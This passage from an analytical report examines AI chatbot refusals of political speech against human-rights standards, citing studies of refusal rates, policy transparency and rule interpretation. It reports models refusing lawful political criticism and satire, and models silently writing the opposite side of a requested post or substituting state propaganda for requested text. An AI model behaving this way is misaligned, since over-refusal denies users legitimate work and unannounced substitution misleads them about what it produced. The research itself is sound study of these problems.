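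A May 2026 study in *Nature* gives some support to the training-data explanation. Researchers at American universities found that government-influenced text in other languages affects models built in the United States (reported in Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people generally do not consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depended on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A state that censors its own press may therefore affect foreign models without trying to, because the models learn from the text left after censorship.

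Some refusals are more obviously tied to the company's home country. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from late 2024 to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused to describe people born in China more often than people born elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, would not describe Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

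Noels and colleagues see signs that some companies tailor their restrictions to a domestic audience, though Baidu's model did not refuse more often about Chinese figures. Some refusals may also have occurred because the model did not know the person. Chinese regulation plausibly explains DeepSeek's silence about Liu, but not an American model's refusal to criticise the king of Thailand, so the causes probably differ from company to company.

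### Arguing either side of a controversy

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has compared companies' written rules with Article 19 and then tested their models. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) scored eight companies on 27 questions about matters such as their free-speech commitments, usage policies and how openly they describe their training. xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, with 65% of the available points. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 scored between 58% and 60%, Mistral Medium 3.1 46%, DeepSeek-V3.1 32% and Qwen3 22%.

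The researchers assessed whether the usage policies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were precise, whether they named a legitimate aim, and whether the company had looked for less restrictive measures. Seven of the eight companies had such rules, but none of the seven clearly stated an aim from Article 19(3) for them. The researchers credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with considering necessity because of statements elsewhere about reducing refusals. That was generous, because a company can reduce refusals without asking whether a particular rule is needed. xAI had no specific rules on either subject and received the highest policy score, 11 out of 16. The ranking rewards permissive policies and gives little indication of how much harm a permissive model might do.

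The researchers then gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects such as responsibility for the war in Ukraine and transgender athletes in women's sport. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Grok 4 accepted every prompt. Llama 4 and Mistral's model accepted 95%, Gemini 91%, GPT-5 and DeepSeek 80%, Claude 73% and Qwen 53%.

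Most models refused requests to promote a view more often than requests to explain it. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied arguments every time but wrote only 58% of the posts. This resembles the Oversight Board's result for flyers and poems, and suggests that models are most likely to refuse to write text that a user could publish as is. Only DeepSeek and Qwen refused to supply arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

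Refusals used to be more common. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of similar prompts and would often argue one side of a dispute but not the other. By the 2025 test, the acceptance rate had risen from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google, and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The researchers added prompts between the two tests, which may account for some of the increase.

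The 2025 test was small, used only English, covered subjects the team chose and sent each prompt once. The team also repeated 12 prompts per model through the ordinary chat pages and found no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring about studies that use programming interfaces. The choice of subjects clearly matters, since Llama 4 accepted almost everything in this test, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments.

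### When a model answers a different question

Counting refusals misses the requests that a model accepts but does not carry out. In a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions of opinion. They asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side. The models refused none of these requests. But when asked for a "no" post, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT-4o wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 13% of the time.

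When asked for five posts arguing against a free-speech position, GPT-4o wrote four that supported it. DeepSeek defended China when asked to write that China was destabilising the Middle East. The user received no notice of the switch in either case.

These figures need some caution because GPT-4o also judged which side each post took, and it matched human reviewers only 89% of the time. Misjudged posts could explain some of the apparent switches, but probably not all, since the same judge found far fewer in the other two models. Gemini switched sides in 2% of "yes" posts and 3% of "no" posts, and Grok in 2% and 6%. A model may also have misunderstood an awkward instruction, such as one to argue that event organisers should not put safety first.

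DeepSeek's responses about Taiwan show how a falling refusal rate can mislead. In February 2025, Dai and colleagues asked it to repeat a Wikipedia text about the island, and it refused. In April it responded, but replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Dai and colleagues did not count such substitutions as refusals, so the model appeared more open by that measure.

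Omissions are harder still to count, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues relied on agreement among models. If at least 80% of them mentioned that a politician had committed a certain kind of crime, for example, a model's silence about it counted as an omission. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out what the others included. The evidence is thin, because the models agreed on a crime-related accusation or contribution for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, so the standard for a complete answer may reflect a Western consensus.

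### Changes that nobody announced

Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks during the summer of 2025 to see whether companies changed what their models refuse. Average refusal rates were low, as expected for encyclopedia articles, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But on subjects that China censors heavily, DeepSeek's refusal rate was about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

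Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%. Texas was then passing a law that lets private individuals sue suppliers of abortion pills. OpenAI had announced no change on the subject, and the researchers could only speculate about a connection.

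Such percentages can rest on very few articles. GPT-5's increase came from two articles, and its refusals cited medical instructions or dangerous details of procedures. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose, so the researchers sent it some of the articles another 100 times each to rule out chance. It openly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the task the other 12 times, but never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. The rise was therefore probably real, whatever its cause.

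People rarely ask a model to repeat an article, and a user who already has the text loses little if the model refuses. The method is more useful for detecting when a company's model has started to treat a subject differently. Journalists or researchers can then test requests that people actually make.

### What a refusal rate proves

Two newer studies show why a high refusal rate is weak evidence of political bias. *PowerBench* (October 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power, and compared this with a control set of other requests. It found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2%, and concluded that the rate depends mainly on the model. A cautious model tends to refuse more of everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) accounts for this by comparing political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. If a model refuses only the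 political ones, general caution cannot explain it.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) took another approach, swapping the countries in scenarios about international conflicts while keeping everything else the same. It also reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries, to measure how much a model's answers vary anyway. Two large Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions. A smaller OpenAI model's answers varied so much after rewording alone that much of its apparent bias was ordinary inconsistency.

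Not every study finds unequal treatment. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used politically sensitive prompts and found that the country had no effect on the pattern of refusals. This is less surprising given that three of the ten models the Oversight Board tested showed little or no gap. Whether a study finds a gap probably depends a good deal on the models and tasks it includes.

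A gap in refusal rates under a fair comparison is good evidence that a model treats similar requests differently, but it does not show which requests the model should have accepted. A model that refused all political writing would have no gap. GPT-5.2 refused almost the same share of flyers and poems in both groups, but it still refused nearly a quarter of the requests for ordinary political criticism.

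A low rate does not prove good judgement either. The Board's violence templates covered both theoretical justifications of violence and poems that might endorse it. A student of political thought who asks when people may overthrow a tyrant has a strong claim to an answer, much stronger than that of someone who wants a poem urging a crowd to attack a minister. Gemini 3 Flash responded to 46% of requests like the student's, at times with just war theory or the right to revolution. An overall refusal rate of 94% does not show how many requests of each kind a model was right to refuse.

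Under Article 19, however, whoever restricts expression has to justify the restriction. If an outside researcher finds that a model refuses to mock one king but readily mocks another, the company should explain the difference, although the difference alone does not prove a violation. The company may fear that some users could go to prison for insulting the first king. It would then have to say so and explain why the same caution applies to a user in Australia. Tang reports that when the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Board's findings, none replied immediately.

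## Legality in rules a company writes for itself

A company explaining why its model mocks one king but not another would first have to point to a rule. The Article 19 test likewise starts by requiring that a restriction be "provided by law". For a state, this requirement has five parts: a regular legal process, publication, precise wording, limits on officials' discretion and, normally, oversight by independent courts. A company cannot supply independent courts, and an appeals body it sets up itself only imitates one. It can do better on the other four parts, though not equally well on each.

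### Whether a company's rule can count as law

Social media companies cannot pass laws, but Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, argues that their rules can still be "provided by law". Relying on the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment, she concludes that any company rule meets this condition if it is public and precise enough to guide conduct. She thinks most companies' rules fall well short. In 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told the US Congress that someone who sat down with its rules and a cup of coffee would not be able to understand them.

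Benesch's reading goes beyond what the Committee said. The Committee set out what a norm needs to be a law, but a norm can meet those requirements without being a law. A monastery's rule can be public and very precise, yet the Committee expressly excludes religious law. Kaye also requires states to adopt restrictions by "regular legal processes", and Benesch's version for companies has no equivalent requirement.

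A company can imitate such a process. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the behaviour document for the models in ChatGPT and its other products. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. In 2018, Kaye cited a review that found companies disclosed less about how they made their private rules than about anything else, so OpenAI's account is an improvement. The process is regular and probably catches many badly drafted rules, but everyone who approves the text works for the company.

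### What the published text leaves out

Legality requires rules to be published, and a company can meet this requirement in full, but companies often publish only some of their rules. Benesch contrasts the standards that Facebook showed its users with the much more detailed manuals it gave its moderators. The public standards banned hate speech against groups such as women or Black people. The news organisation ProPublica revealed that the manual made an exception for "subsets" of those groups, such as female drivers or Black drivers. Users could not have learned this from the public rules. A state that kept such an exception secret would fail the legality test.

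AI companies keep some of their rules private too. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the public version may not include every detail, though it describes that version as fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. It also says that some instructions come from unspecified "detailed policies" and others from system messages that users may never see. In ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to the model's behaviour, such as those made because of a local law, especially when they could affect human rights. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require them to, so a poet who uses another firm's writing app built on them has no such promise.

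Few people read published rules. Benesch cites an experiment in which all 543 students who joined an invented social network accepted its terms, including a paragraph that signed away their first-born children. Legality does not require people to read the rules, and hardly anyone reads statutes. A chatbot could inform people better than a statute book does by citing the relevant rule when it refuses a request. At present this would not help much, because models sometimes cite rules that do not exist.

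### Whether a user could predict the outcome

Kaye wrote in paragraph 46 of his 2018 report that users should be able to predict "with reasonable certainty" which content would break a company's rules. He found that the rules routinely failed this standard, particularly on extremism and hate speech. He recommended that companies explain their rules in more detail, add figures on enforcement, and publish real cases or long, detailed hypothetical ones to show how they apply the rules.

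The hate clause in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's document is a fair test, and the company has not announced a change to it since. The model must not generate hateful content aimed at protected groups, which OpenAI lists as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." The ban covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. It exempts critical, analytical or educational uses that do not endorse the hatred. No user or business customer can switch it off.

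A user could predict many outcomes from this. In two of OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to supply taunts for a gay classmate or a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. Another pair is more useful because it makes predictable what the rule's wording does not. If a user wants to add "no white people" to an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, the model should write the advertisement without those words, but if the user wants "no parents", the model should include it. Nobody could have worked this out from "etc.", and a user who knew that American housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups might have expected the model to leave out "no parents" too.

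Other cases remain open, such as a comedian's request for jokes about people who give up chocolate for Lent. OpenAI lets the model criticise harmful practices, as in its example of a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. But a joke about Lent is also a joke about believers, and the word "insults" is broad enough to cover it. Most users would probably expect the model to write the jokes, but based more on common sense than on the clause.

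The clause on extremism is less predictable. The model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". OpenAI's example is a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS, which hardly anyone would expect the model to write. But the clause does not define "extremist", so it is unclear whether a student could get a poem praising Nelson Mandela's decision to take up arms against apartheid. Mandela remained on an American terrorism watch list until 2008. In OpenAI's sample answers the model describes ISIS as a designated terrorist organisation, which suggests that official lists matter, although the clause does not mention them. If they do, a government could bring its opponents under the clause by listing them.

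When the text is ambiguous, OpenAI wants readers to consult the goals at the start of the document. One goal is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, so the student would also have to guess what might embarrass OpenAI.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023 is older and even harder to apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) restates 56 of its principles as requirements. One requires a response to "be ethical and moral, avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". "Other forms of harm" could include a satire that wounds a president or an honest but negative restaurant review. Anthropic wrote the principles to help a model choose between two draft answers in training, so it may be unfair to judge them as notice to users. But a user who wanted to know what Claude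 would refuse had to rely on them and the company's usage policy.

xAI, which had no specific rules on hate speech or disinformation in 2025, cannot be faulted for vague wording on those subjects. A company needs a rule only for what it refuses, and an unwritten policy becomes a problem when the model starts to refuse.

### How the rules change

OpenAI posts a dated summary when it updates the document. Its *Model Release Notes* contain four of these summaries, from September, October and December 2025 and August 2026, each describing an update the company had already made. The September update placed the rules that nobody can override above OpenAI's own system messages, which had ranked equally with them. In October OpenAI added another such rule, against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The December update set out principles for users under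 18. OpenAI also mentions minor edits that the notes do not list, and refers readers to a public changelog.

This is better than saying nothing, and OpenAI used public input for some of the September changes. Still, the notes do not mention a draft that outsiders could comment on, or a delay before a new rule applies. Kaye wanted companies to assess a new rule's effect on human rights before adopting it, and at least to ask interested users and experts to comment on the assessment.

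Users cannot reliably tell from the date of an update when the model will start to follow it. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour from the present to about three months ahead. Parliaments deal with the same delay by giving a statute a commencement date, and a company could give each clause one. Without these dates, a user who reads a new permission and is then refused cannot tell whether the model has made a mistake or has not yet been trained on the change.

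### A rule that nobody consults

A police officer who wants to arrest a journalist can look up the statute, and a judge can later compare the arrest with it. A model normally answers without looking up the written rule, because training has turned that rule into a habit that determines its answer.

In constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic introduced, a model first drafts answers to harmful requests. According to He and colleagues, a copy of the model then criticises each draft against one randomly chosen principle, and the first model rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers against a randomly chosen principle, and the developers use its choices as the reward for further training. The method does not explicitly check whether the principle applies to the request. A model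 therefore interprets the rules thousands of times during training, but produces nothing like a judge's written reasons to explain its interpretations.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its document. Training may lag behind an update to the document. It may accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

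A user who wants the poem about the president could consult OpenAI's clause on abuse, which says the model should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless the user explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. In the worked example, a short, balding professor asks to be roasted and the model complies. Although the president, unlike the professor, didn't ask to be mocked, a reader would reasonably expect the model to write the satire. Yet GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the flyers and poems in the Oversight Board's test, so a user who had studied the clause would have been surprised fairly often.

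OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a response as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

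These percentages don't measure how often a model wrongly refuses, because many clauses concern matters such as style, and the researchers did not weight the tests by importance or by how people use the models. The tests were also simple, everyday requests, so harder ones might produce more departures. For legality, the totals matter less than what the grader needed to judge compliance. In theory it needed only the document, but it was more accurate when the researchers added a note on what compliance meant in each conversation. If a capable model with the full document benefits from such a note, an ordinary user probably needs one too.

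When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document makes the model more predictable, but it does not restrain the company, just as a government would not limit police discretion by rewriting a statute whenever the police exceeded it. The written rule restrains the company only if a refusal that the text does not support counts as an error, at least until the company changes the text for a reason other than to accommodate that refusal.

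A company can limit its staff's discretion more easily than its model's. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Employees can read and obey that promise, so it resembles an ordinary legal limit on officials more closely than any rule about what the model may write does.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Even a model that tried to follow every rule would have to decide what each one requires. He et al., most of them at Princeton University, measured how much models disagree about this. They took real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat, a large collection, and asked five open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta whether the chatbot's response complied with each of the 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution.

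For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the share was above 85%. One required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to clearly recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, the five would still fail to agree in about half of the conversations. The 85% figure is much worse than that, and not far below the 94% expected if each model answered by coin toss. But some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because many WildChat conversations have nothing to do with discrimination, and it is unclear whether a correct answer about a spreadsheet "recognises" a right to equality. The models may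 have disagreed more about whether the rule applied than about what equality means.

For a finer measure, the researchers used entropy, which is zero when all interpreters agree and highest when they split evenly:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach answer y, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With two answers and logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1. A panel of five scores 0.72 if it splits four to one and 0.97 if it splits three to two.

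He and colleagues then tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, much as established principles guide courts. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions, including one to read a rule narrowly, by its words, and one to read it broadly, by its purpose. They tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

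Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though most leaned towards a narrow reading of the rule on toxicity, racism and sexism. The broad default is worrying for restrictions on expression, which human rights bodies usually read narrowly.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once for each way of reading. The researchers kept wordings that reduced disagreement. One version of the method also penalised large edits to keep the rule close to the original. They applied the method to five rules, and average entropy fell close to zero for each. For a rule on threats to humanity, it fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Seven people checked whether the meaning had changed, and most saw no substantial shift in the chosen wordings.

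One of the five rules, on freedom of expression, originally required a response to "respect" the freedoms of thought, opinion, expression and others. The new wording requires that the response "must not contain any content that violates" them, and average entropy fell from 0.317 to 0.051. A reader could take the original as a reason to write the poet's satire, but not the new wording, because a refusal contains no content that violates anyone's freedom of expression. The models may agree more only because almost any response now complies. A drafter who aims only for agreement can get it by requiring less, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee what the rule's author intended.

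### Evasion and rigidity

Companies have long resisted publishing their detailed rules because people might use them to evade enforcement. Benesch offers three replies. First, conduct that barely complies with a rule is still permitted, and a company that thinks it shouldn't be should change the rule. Second, determined users can find a rule's limits anyway by testing many posts from many accounts. Third, vague public rules let companies make exceptions without admitting it.

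Her first reply is weaker for AI models, because a harmless request can be one step in a harmful plan. OpenAI gives an example about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should refuse if the user says the figure is for buying enough explosives, but should do the calculation if the user asks only for the volume. Anyone who reads the example learns to leave out the purpose. The model would then help with a plan that OpenAI does not approve of, because it cannot detect the plan. Her second reply still works, since the same person would learn as much by asking twice.

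A company can also state plainly what it forbids without publishing how it detects violations, including the signs that trigger an investigation of an account. Similarly, a tax authority tells people what they owe but not how it chooses which returns to audit.

The other objection is that precise rules make a model rigid. A rule that lists forbidden words will block a historian who quotes them, but a broad principle lets the model consider the context. Law faces the same choice, and He and colleagues accept that vague standards can work better when the future is uncertain. They add that vagueness is safer where institutions can correct bad interpretations. AI training lacks the main ones: a record of what the drafters meant, a duty to follow earlier decisions, and a higher court.

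Principles with worked examples are a reasonable middle course. OpenAI argues that a more capable model would not remove the need for them. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate about what a model should refuse, and the model would in effect decide. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen disputes. Kaye similarly asked companies in 2018 to build up a "case law" of their decisions so that outsiders could see how they interpret their standards.

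OpenAI writes its own examples and deliberately keeps them few, although its 596 test conversations add many more hypotheticals. Kaye also wanted cases that companies had decided themselves. Real refusals would be more informative because they would include ones that embarrass the company, such as refusing to write a flyer against one leader when the model would write one against another. Privacy is an obstacle, since people confide in chatbots, but a company could reword the requests before publishing them. It could then use them to test the next model, which would give earlier decisions some influence over later ones.

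### Legality or good notice

A company's rules do not lack legality merely because nobody elected the people who write them. Article 19 requires a law, and many states party to the Covenant are not democracies. A statute passed by a one-party parliament can be "provided by law" and still fail the test on other grounds. Such a statute has public authority over everyone in the territory, whether or not they have agreed to it. A usage policy lacks that authority and binds users because they clicked to accept it, which is why German judges treat such rules as contract terms.

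Companies have tried to involve the public in writing their rules. In an exercise that He and colleagues describe, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a model and vote on them. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The developers kept statements that won enough agreement across opinion groups, filtered out some that conflicted, and reworded the rest for training. Some proposals were frivolous or harmful despite screening, and the developers had no good way to tell bad faith from an unpopular minority view.

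Such a vote is useful consultation, but it does not make the result legislation. The company chose whom to ask and could have ignored their answers. People outside the United States did not take part, though many use the models. A majority vote is also an awkward way to decide which speech a model should refuse, because freedom of expression mainly protects speech that majorities dislike.

"Good notice" is therefore the more accurate name for what a company can achieve. Notice is valuable because a poet who knows in advance that a model will not mock presidents can save time by choosing another model. A company could also make its rules harder to change at will by publishing new restrictions before they apply and keeping old versions available for comparison. But if a company announced a ban on mocking presidents months ahead, worded it precisely and trained its model to follow it every time,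 the poet could not complain that the rule was secret or vague and would have to object to its purpose.

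## Legitimate aims and a company's own reasons

If a company banned the mockery of presidents, the Article 19 test would require it to name a purpose from the same list governments must use: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. But a company has many reasons for turning work away that no government has, and most of them are not on that list.

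### Why the list is closed

The necessity condition allows a restriction only if nothing milder would achieve its aim. If governments could add aims of their own, they could always choose one that fits the restriction they want, and the condition would not constrain them. For example, a government could justify a ban on mocking the president by saying its aim is to spare him mockery. Because the list of legitimate aims is closed, the government has to name something on the list that the mockery endangers and produce evidence of the danger.

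This rules out many purposes that governments have. A ministry may not silence people to attract tourists, hold a coalition together or preserve the dignity of parliament. Some of these purposes are respectable, and the ministry can pursue them in other ways, such as by advertising to tourists.

"Rights of others" is the easiest entry to stretch. Members of the UN Human Rights Committee disagreed about it while drafting their general comment, according to the UN record of one meeting. Gerald Neuman found it unclear whether the draft covered only human rights. Sir Nigel Rodley wanted to keep the word "includes", which left room for other rights, but warned against endorsing rights in national law that go further than international human rights law. Fabián Salvioli opposed any broadening. The final text kept "includes" and gave the protection of voters as an example.

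The choice of word is important for companies because property, contract and commercial freedom are mainly matters of national law. If they count as "rights of others", a company can fit almost any business reason into the list of legitimate aims.

### Why AI companies refuse

Companies' published rules mostly concern harms that the list covers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of AI providers' terms, found that most providers have clauses on child protection, privacy, incitement to violence and the disruption of critical infrastructure. Some providers also forbid content involving bullying, self-harm, eating disorders or cruelty to animals, although xAI does not specifically mention these. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google have specific terms on sexually explicit material.

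A usage policy contains the reasons that a company is happy to publish. It may have others, and OpenAI openly lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its behaviour document. The main reasons fit the list unevenly:

| Reason for refusing | Example of a request | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | How to poison a neighbour | Rights of others |
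| Harm to the user | How to live on 300 calories a day | Public health, at most |
| Legal liability | A false story that a named dentist steals | The aim of the law behind the liability, if it has a listed one |
| The company's reputation | A crude poem that a newspaper might quote | None |
| Advertisers and business customers | A satire of a minister whose department buys the model | None |
| Cost | A 300-page novel on a free account | None |
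| Keeping a product on its task | A poem from a coding assistant | None |
| User taste | Swearing in a wedding speech | Usually none, occasionally morals |

Harm to the user is harder to fit under a legitimate aim for a chatbot than for a social network. A post about extreme dieting reaches other people, but in a private chat the person who asks is often the only reader. Public health may justify a general rule that protects vulnerable users, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to answer a well-informed adult.

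A company's fear of a lawsuit is not a legitimate aim, but the law behind the lawsuit may have one. If a dentist could sue for defamation, for example, the company can rely on the aim of protecting the dentist's reputation. A law that bans all criticism of a king has no legitimate aim, so the company can't rely on it in the same way.

Article 19(3) lists protecting the reputations of "others" as a legitimate aim. A government may protect a company from damaging lies on this ground because the company is separate from the government. A company that imposes the restriction itself cannot use this ground to protect its own reputation.

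Many refusals based on cost or on what the tool is for, such as a bank's chatbot refusing to write poems, need no legitimate aim because they don't interfere with anyone's expression. The closed list of legitimate aims matters most when a company offers a tool for writing almost anything and then refuses a request because of what the user wants to say.

Companies often have several reasons for a rule. A company may refuse to write a recruiting pamphlet for a terrorist group both because the pamphlet could get people killed and because customers would leave. Benesch lists such mixed motives among the questions she leaves open. One workable test is whether the listed aim would justify the rule by itself. If it would, the commercial motive doesn't make the rule less legitimate, just as a good public health law is still good if it wins the minister votes. But if the company would drop the rule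 as soon as it stopped being profitable, an outsider should suspect that the public aim is a pretext.

### What to do with commercial reasons

The strictest solution is to forbid companies from relying on their own reasons. *A framework of first reference* (2021), by the Danish think tank Justitia, takes this approach to social media, requiring moderation to be legitimate, necessary and proportionate within the grounds of Article 19(3). In *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018), the legal scholar Evelyn Mary Aswad examined Twitter's hate speech rules against the same standard and concluded that companies could and should base their speech codes on it, though some issues in applying a standard for states to companies needed more discussion.

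Benesch reports that Aswad doubted companies whose main goal is profit could be expected to put the public interest first. Benesch answers that law and public pressure have already made other industries pollute less, stop employing children and build safer cars, and that social media companies should be no exception. Profit and the public interest can also coincide, since users and advertisers dislike abuse. But she concedes that companies restrict spam and clickbait out of self-interest, and that Article 19 does not seem to cover either.

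Her comparison is not enough to justify a closed list. A carmaker has to fit seat belts even if they are unprofitable, but it may still choose the colours that sell best. Safety law limits the pursuit of profit without banning profit as a reason. Under a closed list, a company could never restrict expression for a commercial reason, however trivial the restriction.

If the closed list of legitimate aims applied to every refusal, a maths tutor for children could still decline to write sexual stories, because children's rights and public morals are good grounds. But it could not decline to discuss football during a lesson on fractions, and a coding assistant would have to write the poet's satire. Nobody could sell a specialised product under that rule. The result is more attractive for a general chatbot, since the company could no longer refuse the satire for fear that a newspaper might quote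 it or a minister might cancel a contract.

A company could avoid these results by reading "rights of others" broadly. The tutor's limits would protect parents' rights over their children's education, and the coding assistant's would protect the employer who pays for it. But the same reading would let the general chatbot refuse the satire to protect an advertiser's freedom to do business. Benesch warns that a broad reading would turn the phrase into a "giant umbrella" over almost any restriction. Her example is a ban on all insults, which a company could present as protecting reputations.

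Governments might also take advantage of the broad reading. If a company may suppress satire to protect its advertisers' rights, a ministry may try to suppress it to protect hotel owners' rights. Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, quotes Aswad's observation that companies applying Article 19(3) could produce a stream of new "jurisprudence" and influence the law. Companies make far more decisions than the Committee does, so their loose readings could spread.

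The remaining possibility is to openly add the company's interests to the list of legitimate aims. Douek comes closest to this. She accepts that human rights law does not give corporations freedom of expression, but thinks business interests "cannot be an entirely illegitimate consideration". Without some freedom to remove lawful material, a social network would fill with spam and pornography. She also sees value in services having different aims, such as bringing joy or letting everybody speak. She cites proposals to demand more of a company as its dominance or its influence on democracy grows. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 similarly accepts that companies may adopt stricter rules for editorial reasons, but would give them less room to do so if they dominate the market.

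Benesch raises a possible way to admit exceptions openly. States may enter reservations when they join a treaty, and she asks whether companies unwilling to accept the whole law should have something similar. The tutor's makers could declare that it teaches only maths, and the coding assistant's makers could declare that it handles only software. Both products would pass easily. The general chatbot's makers could also declare that it won't write political satire because their business customers dislike it. The poet would at least learn the real reason and could go elsewhere.

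But if any declared interest were enough, a company could meet the condition just by declaring its interest. A sensible limit is to let a company decide what a product is for, but not which opinions it will serve within that purpose. The company could then defend a chatbot that writes no satire of any politician as a narrower product, but not one that mocks opposition leaders and spares the minister who buys the model. This limit is less than Kaye asked for in 2018, but it would still exclude the commercial reasons most dangerous to political speech. It also fits the German rule that Facebook may not arbitrarily single out political opinions.

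### Whether a company can judge a threat

A company that relies on a listed aim still has to judge whether the threat is real. Kaye doubted that companies could always do so. In a 2019 report on online hate speech, which Douek quotes, he wrote that governments are better placed than companies to judge dangers such as a riot or an attack on the state. He wanted companies to restrict hate speech on grounds of public order or national security only under a legal order from a state.

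Benesch also bars companies from relying on national security, because she thinks doing so would intrude on a state's sovereignty. But she would let them rely on public order to prevent severe disruption such as mass violence. She and Kaye therefore disagree about a company that foresees a massacre before any government has ordered it to act.

Douek has the same doubt about the other aims. A platform may not know how much a rumour has damaged someone's reputation elsewhere. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies looked to health authorities whose messages on masks and the drug hydroxychloroquine were unclear or wrong, and both subjects became political. On morals, she cites a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man, which somebody had sent to her family and employer to harass her. Both people in the photograph were fully clothed, and a reviewer in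 California might have seen nothing wrong with it.

An AI company can often avoid the hardest judgements, such as what national security requires. Protecting people's right to life is enough reason to refuse a request for a nerve gas recipe or for help shutting down a hospital's computers.

An AI company also can't wait for a court order. A social network can leave a post online while a ministry seeks one, but a chatbot has to respond within seconds, and the text the user wants doesn't exist yet. Answering is a decision, just as refusing is. Relying on government orders would be especially awkward for satire, since the government may be the target.

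Companies can get some of the expertise they lack from others. Benesch suggests local councils of advisers from outside government, who could explain what people in a country find indecent. Such advice would have helped with the photograph from India, but it would help less in a pandemic, when the experts themselves disagree or change their minds.

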